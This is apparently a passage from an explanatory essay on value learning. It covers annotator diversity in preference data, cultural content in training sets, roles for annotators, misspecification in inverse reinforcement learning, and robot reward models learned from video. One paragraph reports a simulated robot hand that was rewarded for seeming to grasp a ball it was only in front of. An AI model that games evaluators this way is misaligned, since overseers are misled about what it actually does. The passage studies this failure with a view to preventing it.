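The example also shows why it matters who the annotators are, which most preference datasets don't record. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, is an exception. About 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. They also described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. The models ranked differently depending on which region's participants the researchers counted. But participants chose what to talk about, so a model may have ranked higher in one region partly because people there asked it different things. PRISM also averaged only 20 people per country, too few to establish what people in most of those countries prefer.

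Another weakness of preference data is that the answers annotators compare can be too similar. If both answers assume that someone's father should go into a care home, an annotator who disagrees has no way to show it, just as when a label set is missing a category. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem in a project called Community Alignment, described in 2025. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models did. A more diverse pool of annotators would not have solved the problem alone, so they had models write deliberately different answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

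### Cultural content in training data

The prompts also matter, since annotators can't express a view about funerals or filial duty if no prompt raises the subject. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mark which of 5.6 million examples had cultural content, such as customs, festivals, stereotypes or political values.

| Dataset | Stage of training | Share with cultural content |
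|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | pretraining on web text | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | learning to follow instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | learning from preferences | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | learning to reason | 0.8% |
| PRISM | learning from preferences | 50% |

The share rises from 12% to 18% between the instruction data and UltraFeedback, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from each stage to the next. The large drop after pretraining is clearer, and it occurs because 42% of the Dolci examples and 89% of the OpenThoughts examples are mathematics. The method exaggerates this drop somewhat because the team marked whole documents for pretraining but only the users' prompts for later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention a custom.

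"Culture" is also a difficult label to apply. On English examples, the machine labeller's chance-corrected agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.27, and the humans' agreement with one another was little better, at 0.32. The percentages are therefore rough, but the difference between 65% and 12% is too large to come from careless labels alone.

A dataset can include prompts about a culture without including judgments from people who belong to it. In UltraFeedback, AI models supplied the feedback on the answers, so a question about a Nepali festival would count as cultural content even though no one from Nepal had judged the reply. PRISM has both cultural prompts and human judges, but it is tiny compared with the datasets that developers normally use.

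### Coyne's three roles for annotators

Deciding who should judge the answers requires knowing what the judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to confuse.

Designers may use annotators to apply the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time to judge themselves. An annotator in this role who disagrees with the designers is wrong. OpenAI's researchers said in 2022 that they were training the model InstructGPT to match their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for the annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

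Alternatively, annotators may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because the company let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement.

In the third role, authority, the annotators' decision counts because of whom they represent, as a legislature's does, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne holds that a single annotator lacks this authority, but that a random or representative group could have it if the designers agreed to be bound by the group's decision.

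Coyne does not discuss Delphi, but the distinction applies to it as well. The examples for chat models are Coyne's.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to merge answers | Question for Delphi | Question for a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | people who agree with the designers | majority vote | What would the researchers say about this action? | Should the tone be excited or neutral? |
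| Evidence about a fact | people with relevant knowledge | majority vote is usually enough | Is the action really wrong? | Is this dose of medicine correct? |
| Evidence about a community | a representative sample | keep the shares | What do Americans think of the action? | Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? |
| Authority | a random, representative group | a rule that is fair to those who lose, perhaps majority vote | Which norms must the model follow? | Should the model take a stance on a disputed election? |

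Jiang and colleagues say they did not adapt the Norm Bank to their own values, and so reject the idea that Delphi's annotators acted as an extension of the researchers. Their later versions moved towards that role, because the researchers made choices that did not come from the crowd. They selected the extra queries for Delphi+ to correct what they saw as bias, and they added ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert to the version with explicit rules. They had good reasons for both changes.

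They leave open whether the crowd provides evidence about moral facts. They point out that someone who believes in such facts could compare annotators to people guessing the number of marbles in a jar, whose average guess is often close to the truth. Averaging works only if errors cancel out. If 101 annotators judge independently and each is right with probability 0.6, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers the probability to 0.4, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and recruiting more annotators makes the result worse. To provide such evidence, Delphi would need people whose experience lets them notice different harms, rather than a larger number of similar people.

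Delphi is best understood as evidence of a community's moral judgments, which is what Jiang and colleagues mean by calling it descriptive. Such evidence should come from a representative sample and show how opinion divides, but the Norm Bank's annotators were not representative and Delphi returns only one verdict. A better version would report, for example, that 70% of Americans consider an action rude, and it would need new data from other countries before being used there.

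The annotators had no authority over Delphi. They wrote their rules and stories for earlier datasets, and nobody could have told them they were deciding the ethics of a model that didn't yet exist.

Preference data are harder to classify because a single choice between two answers can involve several roles. For example, an annotator may have to choose between an answer to a medical question that gives the right dose in an unpleasant tone and a friendly answer that is wrong. Coyne notes that OpenAI told annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to apply. Some annotators may have guessed at company policy, while others gave their own opinion or tried to represent the public. No aggregation method can separate these kinds of judgment afterwards, not even the models of individual annotators that the toxicity researchers built.

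Coyne therefore recommends asking about each quality separately, with different annotators, instructions and rules for merging the answers. Pharmacists could check the dose, the company's own staff could set the tone, and a random sample of the public could decide when the model should decline to discuss politics. This is sound advice, though it costs more. It also makes it easier to spot a company that presents its annotators as representatives of the public but drops those who disagree with it. This abuse lets the company pass on some of the blame for bad answers without giving up control.

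Some of Coyne's classifications are doubtful. Coyne counts *Jury Learning* as a case of authority, but its operator picks the jurors and a model predicts their votes. Coyne would also let a representative group decide whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election. Putting a matter of fact to a vote is odd, even if the vote is only about whether to mention it.

With separate questions, someone must also decide how much each answer counts, for instance when the most helpful reply offends many people. Coyne replies that designers can ask which of the three roles should decide this too. A representative group could set the weights, but the designers would still have to choose to ask that group.

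## Inferring what people value from labelled behaviour

Value learning can start from what people do, as well as from stated moral judgments, like those of Delphi's annotators, or stated preferences, like those of people who compare chatbot answers. A program infers what a person seems to want from their behaviour, and an AI system then acts on the result. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function, which scores states and actions, and a program searches for behaviour with a high total score. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

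Stuart Russell and other researchers have proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to teach human values to powerful AI systems. When the data is video, someone, or a model trained on someone's labels, must first decide what the people in it are doing, because the video itself contains only pixels. Part of IRL's appeal is that it seems to need no annotators, since any record of human behaviour could serve as data.

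### What the method takes as given

An IRL program receives a list of situations, called states, and the action that a person took in each. It gives every candidate reward function R a starting probability P(R), then updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | s₀…sₙ, a₀…aₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Each factor after P(R) is the probability that someone with reward function R would take action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Calculating it requires a model of how people turn wants into actions. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

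P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best action.

The formula has no term for uncertainty about its inputs. All the actions must belong to one agent, so someone must already have decided who the agent is. Each action must come from a fixed list. Because the simplest version assumes that people know what state they are in, sᵢ also describes what the person knew. These inputs are reliable for a driver parking a car, since sensors can record the steering wheel and the brakes, but for a film they come from labels.

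### Pilots in a cockpit

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans argued that these inputs must themselves be inferred when the data is video, and that mistakes in inferring them lead to mistakes about values. They imagine a film of two pilots flying a plane. The frames show only part of the scene and often jump forward in time, and an action can be as slight as a nod or a nudge of the controls. During the film, someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex.

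Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on whether he chose it. An engineer who runs an off-the-shelf action classifier on the film answers that question without examining what happened in the pilot's mind. A classifier trained on AVA, for example, has one label, "fight/hit (a person)", for both deliberate attacks and reflexes. If the engineer counts the blow as a choice, it becomes evidence for every reward function that makes hitting someone worthwhile, from a wish to stay alive to a liking for fights. If the engineer excludes it as a reflex, it provides no evidence about the pilot's values. IRL can't be used to determine which treatment is right, because its data don't include the mental process that leads from a person's wants to the blow.

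Classifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, so the difficulty of spotting a nod is less of an objection now. But a classifier that reproduced its annotators' labels perfectly would still reproduce their failure to separate reflexes from choices.

### A walk to a closed café

A person's knowledge is often harder to observe than her actions. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A program built on the assumption that she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk.

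Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Before the woman leaves home, the program considers it equally likely that she wants coffee and that she wants a walk. Someone who wants a walk sets out in this direction with probability 0.4, whether or not the café is open. Someone who wants coffee sets out with probability 0.9 if she thinks the café is open, but only 0.05 if she knows it is closed. If an annotator labels her as knowing, the probability that she wanted coffee is

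(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.11.

| Label for what she knew | Chance that a coffee-lover sets out | Chance that a walker sets out | Inferred probability that she wanted coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| knew the café was closed | 0.05 | 0.4 | 11% |
| did not know | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% |
| annotators evenly split | 0.475 | 0.4 | 54% |

The woman, the street and the action are the same in every row. The last row uses a soft label, which treats the share of annotators who thought she knew as the probability that she did. This helps only if that share matches the real probability.

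More data can make the error worse. Suppose the woman sets out for a different café on each of three evenings, not knowing that it has closed. If annotators label her as knowing about the closure every time, the program multiplies by the same misleading factor three times, and the probability that she likes coffee falls to 0.2%. With correct labels, it rises to 92%.

### Someone the detector misses

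A mistake about who is present has different consequences. Suppose a program adds up the preferences it infers for the people in a video to decide whether the café should stay open an hour later. Staying open is worth +1 to a customer and −2 to the barista, who wants to go home. The total is −1, so the café should close. If the detector misses the barista, who is half hidden by the coffee machine, the total is +1 and the café stays open.

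The program has no record of the barista as a person who could have wishes, which is different from giving those wishes little weight. Improving its estimates of the customers' wishes therefore doesn't correct the omission. The omission also distorts what the program infers about other people. If a customer leaves promptly so that the barista can lock up, the program will infer that the customer has lost interest in coffee.

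Real systems miss people, as in Open Images and the Tempe crash, and a value-learning program that relied on similar labels would have the same gaps.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Even with perfect labels, the assumed model of behaviour can fail to match how people really behave, which researchers call misspecification. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One program modelled her as rational apart from random slips. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Another program allowed for the possibility that Alice gave too much weight to immediate costs, as procrastinators do, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

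Testing a model's predictions may not reveal that it is wrong about what a person values. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model based on the assumption that she enjoys the work predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that correctly represents her goal but gets a few details wrong could score lower. Short clips make the error harder to detect, since a dataset of three-second actions by thousands of people contains the boring work but rarely the goal.

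People may also have fewer options than a program assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one he notices. He misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A program that assumes he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

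To measure the harm from such mistakes, they simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava, and gave the program a wrong list of the routes each person could have shown. Regret is the reward lost compared with a program that had the right list, so it is negative when the wrong list happened to help.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Program's list compared with the real one | Average regret |
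|---|---|---|
| yes | some real options missing | 0.04 |
| yes | extra options added | −0.04 |
| yes | some missing and some added | −0.001 |
| no | extra options added | 0.228 |
| no | some missing and some added | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did no harm, though a few did a lot. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad one, which was the worst route on the program's list. The program then inferred that the person was trying to touch as much lava as possible, which was the opposite of the truth.

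Freedman and colleagues also proved that expected regret is zero if the person makes the same choice from the real list and the assumed one, and if each pair of lists is as likely to occur with their roles swapped. Swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain, so losses and gains cancel out on average. Real mistakes need not be symmetrical, since observers may regularly overlook the same constraints, such as poverty.

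They suggest that designers give the program a long list of options, because the worst cases occur when the list leaves out real ones. This is sensible, but it wouldn't help the shopper. In his case the program's list was already too long, because it included a packet he had not noticed.

### Large errors from small mistakes

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model makes the inferred values slightly wrong or badly wrong. The mathematical results support both possibilities.

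Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that a program can infer a person's reward badly wrong even when its model of their behaviour is almost correct. The result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data. The squared error in this person's inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction alters behaviour at precisely the actions in the data, and they argue that such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

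Their positive result limits the average error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × average of D(real behaviour ‖ assumed model)

θ* is the list of numbers that defines the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred list, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average on the right covers the states that the person actually visits. If the assumed model becomes twice as accurate by this measure, the limit on the squared error halves.

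The bound assumes that the data single out one best reward. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward grows, it can't become more likely again as the reward grows further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. Even when it holds, the bound allows very large errors if c is tiny.

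The researchers tested the idea with ten people who played a game of landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to imitate the players' combined behaviour. They then mixed this policy with near-perfect play in different proportions to make several models of how people play. The closer a model was to the players' behaviour, the more accurately the researchers could use it to infer the goal. This is encouraging, but they only had to infer a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, and people's values are more complex.

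Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate, given unlimited data. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds a reward that makes the right behaviour best, as long as people might take any action and are most likely to take the best ones. Alice fails this condition, since on most days she was most likely to wait. The program can rank all possible policies correctly if it is wrong about β, but not if it is wrong about anything else. A program that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts, or wrong probabilities for what each action leads to.

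In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would yield a nearly correct reward function. A year later they showed that there is no such guarantee (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (both rank all policies alike) to 1 (they rank them in opposite order). For almost any task and any two different discount rates, however close, no standard model of behaviour can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for small errors about the outcomes of actions.

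This happens because a reward function can contain a large bonus for entering a place and a matching penalty for leaving it. At one discount rate the two cancel out, so they have no effect on behaviour. At a slightly different rate they don't fully cancel, and if the bonus is large enough, the difference outweighs everything else the person cares about.

Another of their theorems shows that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, no error in the observed behaviour is small enough to guarantee a distance below 1. Suppose someone values coffee just 0.01 more than a walk. With β = 1, she chooses coffee 50.25% of the time. If she instead valued the walk 0.01 more than coffee, she would choose coffee 49.75% of the time. Misjudging that rate by half a percentage point therefore reverses her inferred preference. The difference would hardly matter to her, but the distance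 doesn't depend on how strong a preference is. Skalse and Abate accept that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

The two groups' results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the discount rate has a limited effect under their assumptions, which exclude cases where several rewards fit the data equally well. Skalse and Abate object that real data usually fit many rewards, and that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds. Both groups agree that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid the worst errors, provided the true one isn't ruled out.

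A label set can limit the rewards a program can infer, because the program can then assign value only to the actions on the list. This may make its answers more stable, but it could also rule out what people actually value. If the list contains kneeling but not prayer, the program can't represent what a worshipper cares about, even with a perfect model of how people choose.

All these theorems measure error against a true reward function, and some writers doubt that people have one. The essay *Humans aren't agents* argues that people want things, but that observers can model them as wanting different things depending on the surroundings and the level of detail. *The AI is the model* adds that seeing a person as having desires at all requires a suitable level of abstraction, and that no single level is correct. Barker and Wright made the same point about describing actions. If this is right,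 a designer has to choose a level before asking whether an inference is accurate. But some inferences are wrong at any sensible level, such as the inference that the woman outside the closed café dislikes coffee.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

People who judge an AI system's behaviour can also be mistaken about what they see. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes attaching the reward to what the evaluator believed had happened. If engineers know that an evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping, and they can train the robot to grasp.

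In their theory, an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand". Her score for a clip is

score = Σ (how strongly she believes a feature is present) × (how much she values it).

The real value of the behaviour is the same sum, calculated with the features that are actually present. If engineers know her features and her beliefs, they can often infer what she values from the scores.

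An annotator's scores don't always determine what she values. Suppose that she values both a secure grip and a gentle one, and that in every clip she believes she sees either both or neither. A score of 3 for a clip with both then shows only that the two values add up to 3, which isn't enough to predict how she would judge a secure but rough grip. Her score for a clip in which she believes she sees only one of them would determine both values. Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine the value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's real features are a weighted sum of the features she believes she saw in the clips. Without prior knowledge about her values, this condition is also necessary.

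In practice, nobody has a list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré call the link between behaviour and features the human's ontology, and they suggest finding a substitute inside a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The substitute is good enough if a linear formula can translate its features into the evaluator's in a way that fits her beliefs, even if the features don't match her concepts one by one. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this. The proposal would fail for an evaluator whose concepts are missing from the model, which could happen if few people who share them wrote the text it learned from.

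Annotators' preferences also depend on what they believe an AI system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so which road an annotator prefers depends on how well she expects the car to drive.

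Researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing, then asked both groups to compare 15 pairs of lawful drives, each with a faster and a more cautious option. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more often (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from participants who had seen no video. The researchers analysed only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people felt confident about, so the result needs repeating.

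In a simulation, annotators' false beliefs about a robot's abilities lowered its performance at one error rate and raised it at another. When half the robot's moves were subject to random error, training on preferences from annotators who expected no errors gave an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 when they expected the true rate. With a 10% error rate, the return was 3.11 when annotators expected no errors and 1.47 when they expected the true rate. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits, which takes little effort and is probably worth doing even on this mixed evidence.

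### Robot rewards from labelled human video

Robot engineers have built working systems that learn rewards from videos of people. An influential early one is DVD (Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator), which Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) introduced in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*. It also aims to obtain a reward from recorded behaviour, but without using the Bayesian formula. The human videos came from Something-Something-V2, a collection of 220,837 clips in 174 action categories, such as "Closing something".

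DVD learns to judge whether two videos show the same task. In each training step, the program draws a clip x, a second clip y with the same label, and a third clip z with a different label. Some of the clips show people and others show a robot. If S is the score that the network gives to a pair, training lowers

L = −log S(x, y) − log(1 − S(x, z)),

which pushes S towards 1 for clips that share a label and towards 0 for clips that don't.

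To use the robot, someone supplies a video of a person doing the task. A second model predicts what the robot's camera would show after each of many possible sequences of movements. DVD scores each predicted video against the human one, using the score as the reward, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues tested a real robot arm in a toy kitchen that had not appeared in training. The robot had two tasks: closing a door, which belonged to a category it had practised elsewhere, and pushing a tissue box to the left, which did not. The table gives successes in 20 attempts.

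| What DVD learned from | Closing the door | Pushing the box left |
|---|---|---|
| no DVD, random movements | 5 | 5 |
| robot videos only | 5 | 6 |
| robot videos and 2 human categories | 7 | 7 |
| robot videos and 6 human categories | 13 | 14 |
| robot videos and 9 human categories | 9 | 11 |
| robot videos and 12 human categories | 10 | 9 |

The human videos clearly helped, although the 65 and 70% success rates that Chen and colleagues emphasise come from the best of four versions. Simulations with many more attempts support the result. On three new tasks, average success was 33% with robot videos only and between 42 and 55% with human videos added. But these tasks were not entirely new to the system, because the part of the network that processes video had already been trained on the whole collection of human videos.

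The labels determine what counts as success for the robot. Two clips labelled "Closing something" count as the same task even if one person slams a door and the other eases it shut because a baby is asleep. Training rewards the network for ignoring that difference, so the robot may learn to close doors without learning what the second person cared about, even when her video is the demonstration. This does little harm in a toy kitchen, and Chen and colleagues tested only coarse tasks. They also list the need for task labels on every human video as a limitation.

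### Rewards from the order of frames

Later systems use timing instead of action labels. *TimeRewarder*, cited in the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), learns from how far apart in time two video frames are. Another survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), covers methods that reward progress through a task and cites DVD among the earlier work.

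*Large Reward Models* (2026) describes how to train a reward model to estimate progress on a task from a video frame, without anyone marking that progress by hand. The videos come from 24 datasets. Twenty contain recordings of real robots, two contain first-person videos of people handling objects, and two come from simulators. A program takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labels them in order from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

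This removes the need for a lot of annotation, and it works well for tasks that people do for the result, such as clearing a table. But the method assumes that the last frame shows what the person wanted. For the woman who goes out for the pleasure of walking, it would rate progress highest when she reaches the closed café. If a cook stops to answer the door, the frames at the door count as progress towards dinner. The method also relies on videos of successful episodes or demonstrations, and someone has to decide that an episode succeeded.

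Researchers still use labels to test such models. *RoboReward* (2026) used human-verified labels to compare 22 models that judge videos of real robots. A fairly small model trained for the purpose was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general models, whose accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. In tests with robots, even small mistakes in the reward could noticeably affect what the robots learned. General models have improved since that comparison in January 2026, but researchers will also need labels they trust to measure the improvement.

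### Broad pretraining and direct questions

The best argument that labels matter less than in 2017 is that large models now apply general knowledge to a video. A model trained on many stories about disappointed customers can infer without an annotator's help that the woman may not have known the café was closed. If it puts the chance that she didn't know at 90%, the inferred probability that she wanted coffee is 67%, close to the 69% from the correct label. It can also describe an action that is missing from a fixed list.

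This knowledge also affects the starting probabilities, and it depends on what the program learned from. In a town where most people take a stroll every evening, a sensible starting probability for the walk might be 80%. From the same trip, the program would then infer only a 36% chance that she wanted coffee, even if it knew she thought the café was open. A model that learned mainly from texts about another town would start from the wrong figure. Ananthram and colleagues' experiments with paintings suggest that this risk is real, since the language of a model's training text affected whose feelings it predicted.

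More recordings of behaviour can't replace such background assumptions. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a program can't learn both what people want and how they make decisions from one set of behaviour if its only guide is a preference for simple explanations. Someone who walks to a closed café may want coffee and not know it's closed, or may know it's closed and just want a walk. The proof doesn't rule out pretraining on text as a source of these assumptions, because text includes people's own accounts of what they knew and wanted.

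Engineers could also ask people about their behaviour. Asking the woman would settle whether she knew the café was closed, and her answer would be better evidence than any onlooker's guess. The first-person kitchen recordings showed how much wearers can add about their reasons. Asking is slow and expensive for large collections, but a program could ask only when the answer would change its conclusion, as it would here.

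People report their values less reliably than they report what they knew. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. His behaviour suggests that he values smoking, and he might say so too. They report a proposal to rely on the choices people make after careful reflection, such as consulting experts or trying out the alternatives, but note that it is still difficult to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm. Someone would also have to decide which choices count as reflective, and annotators from different cultures might disagree about whether following a parent's advice counts.

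Direct questions also reach only the people someone has thought to ask. A program that uses the boxes in a video to choose whom to ask about the café's closing time would ask the customers but not the barista, who has no box.
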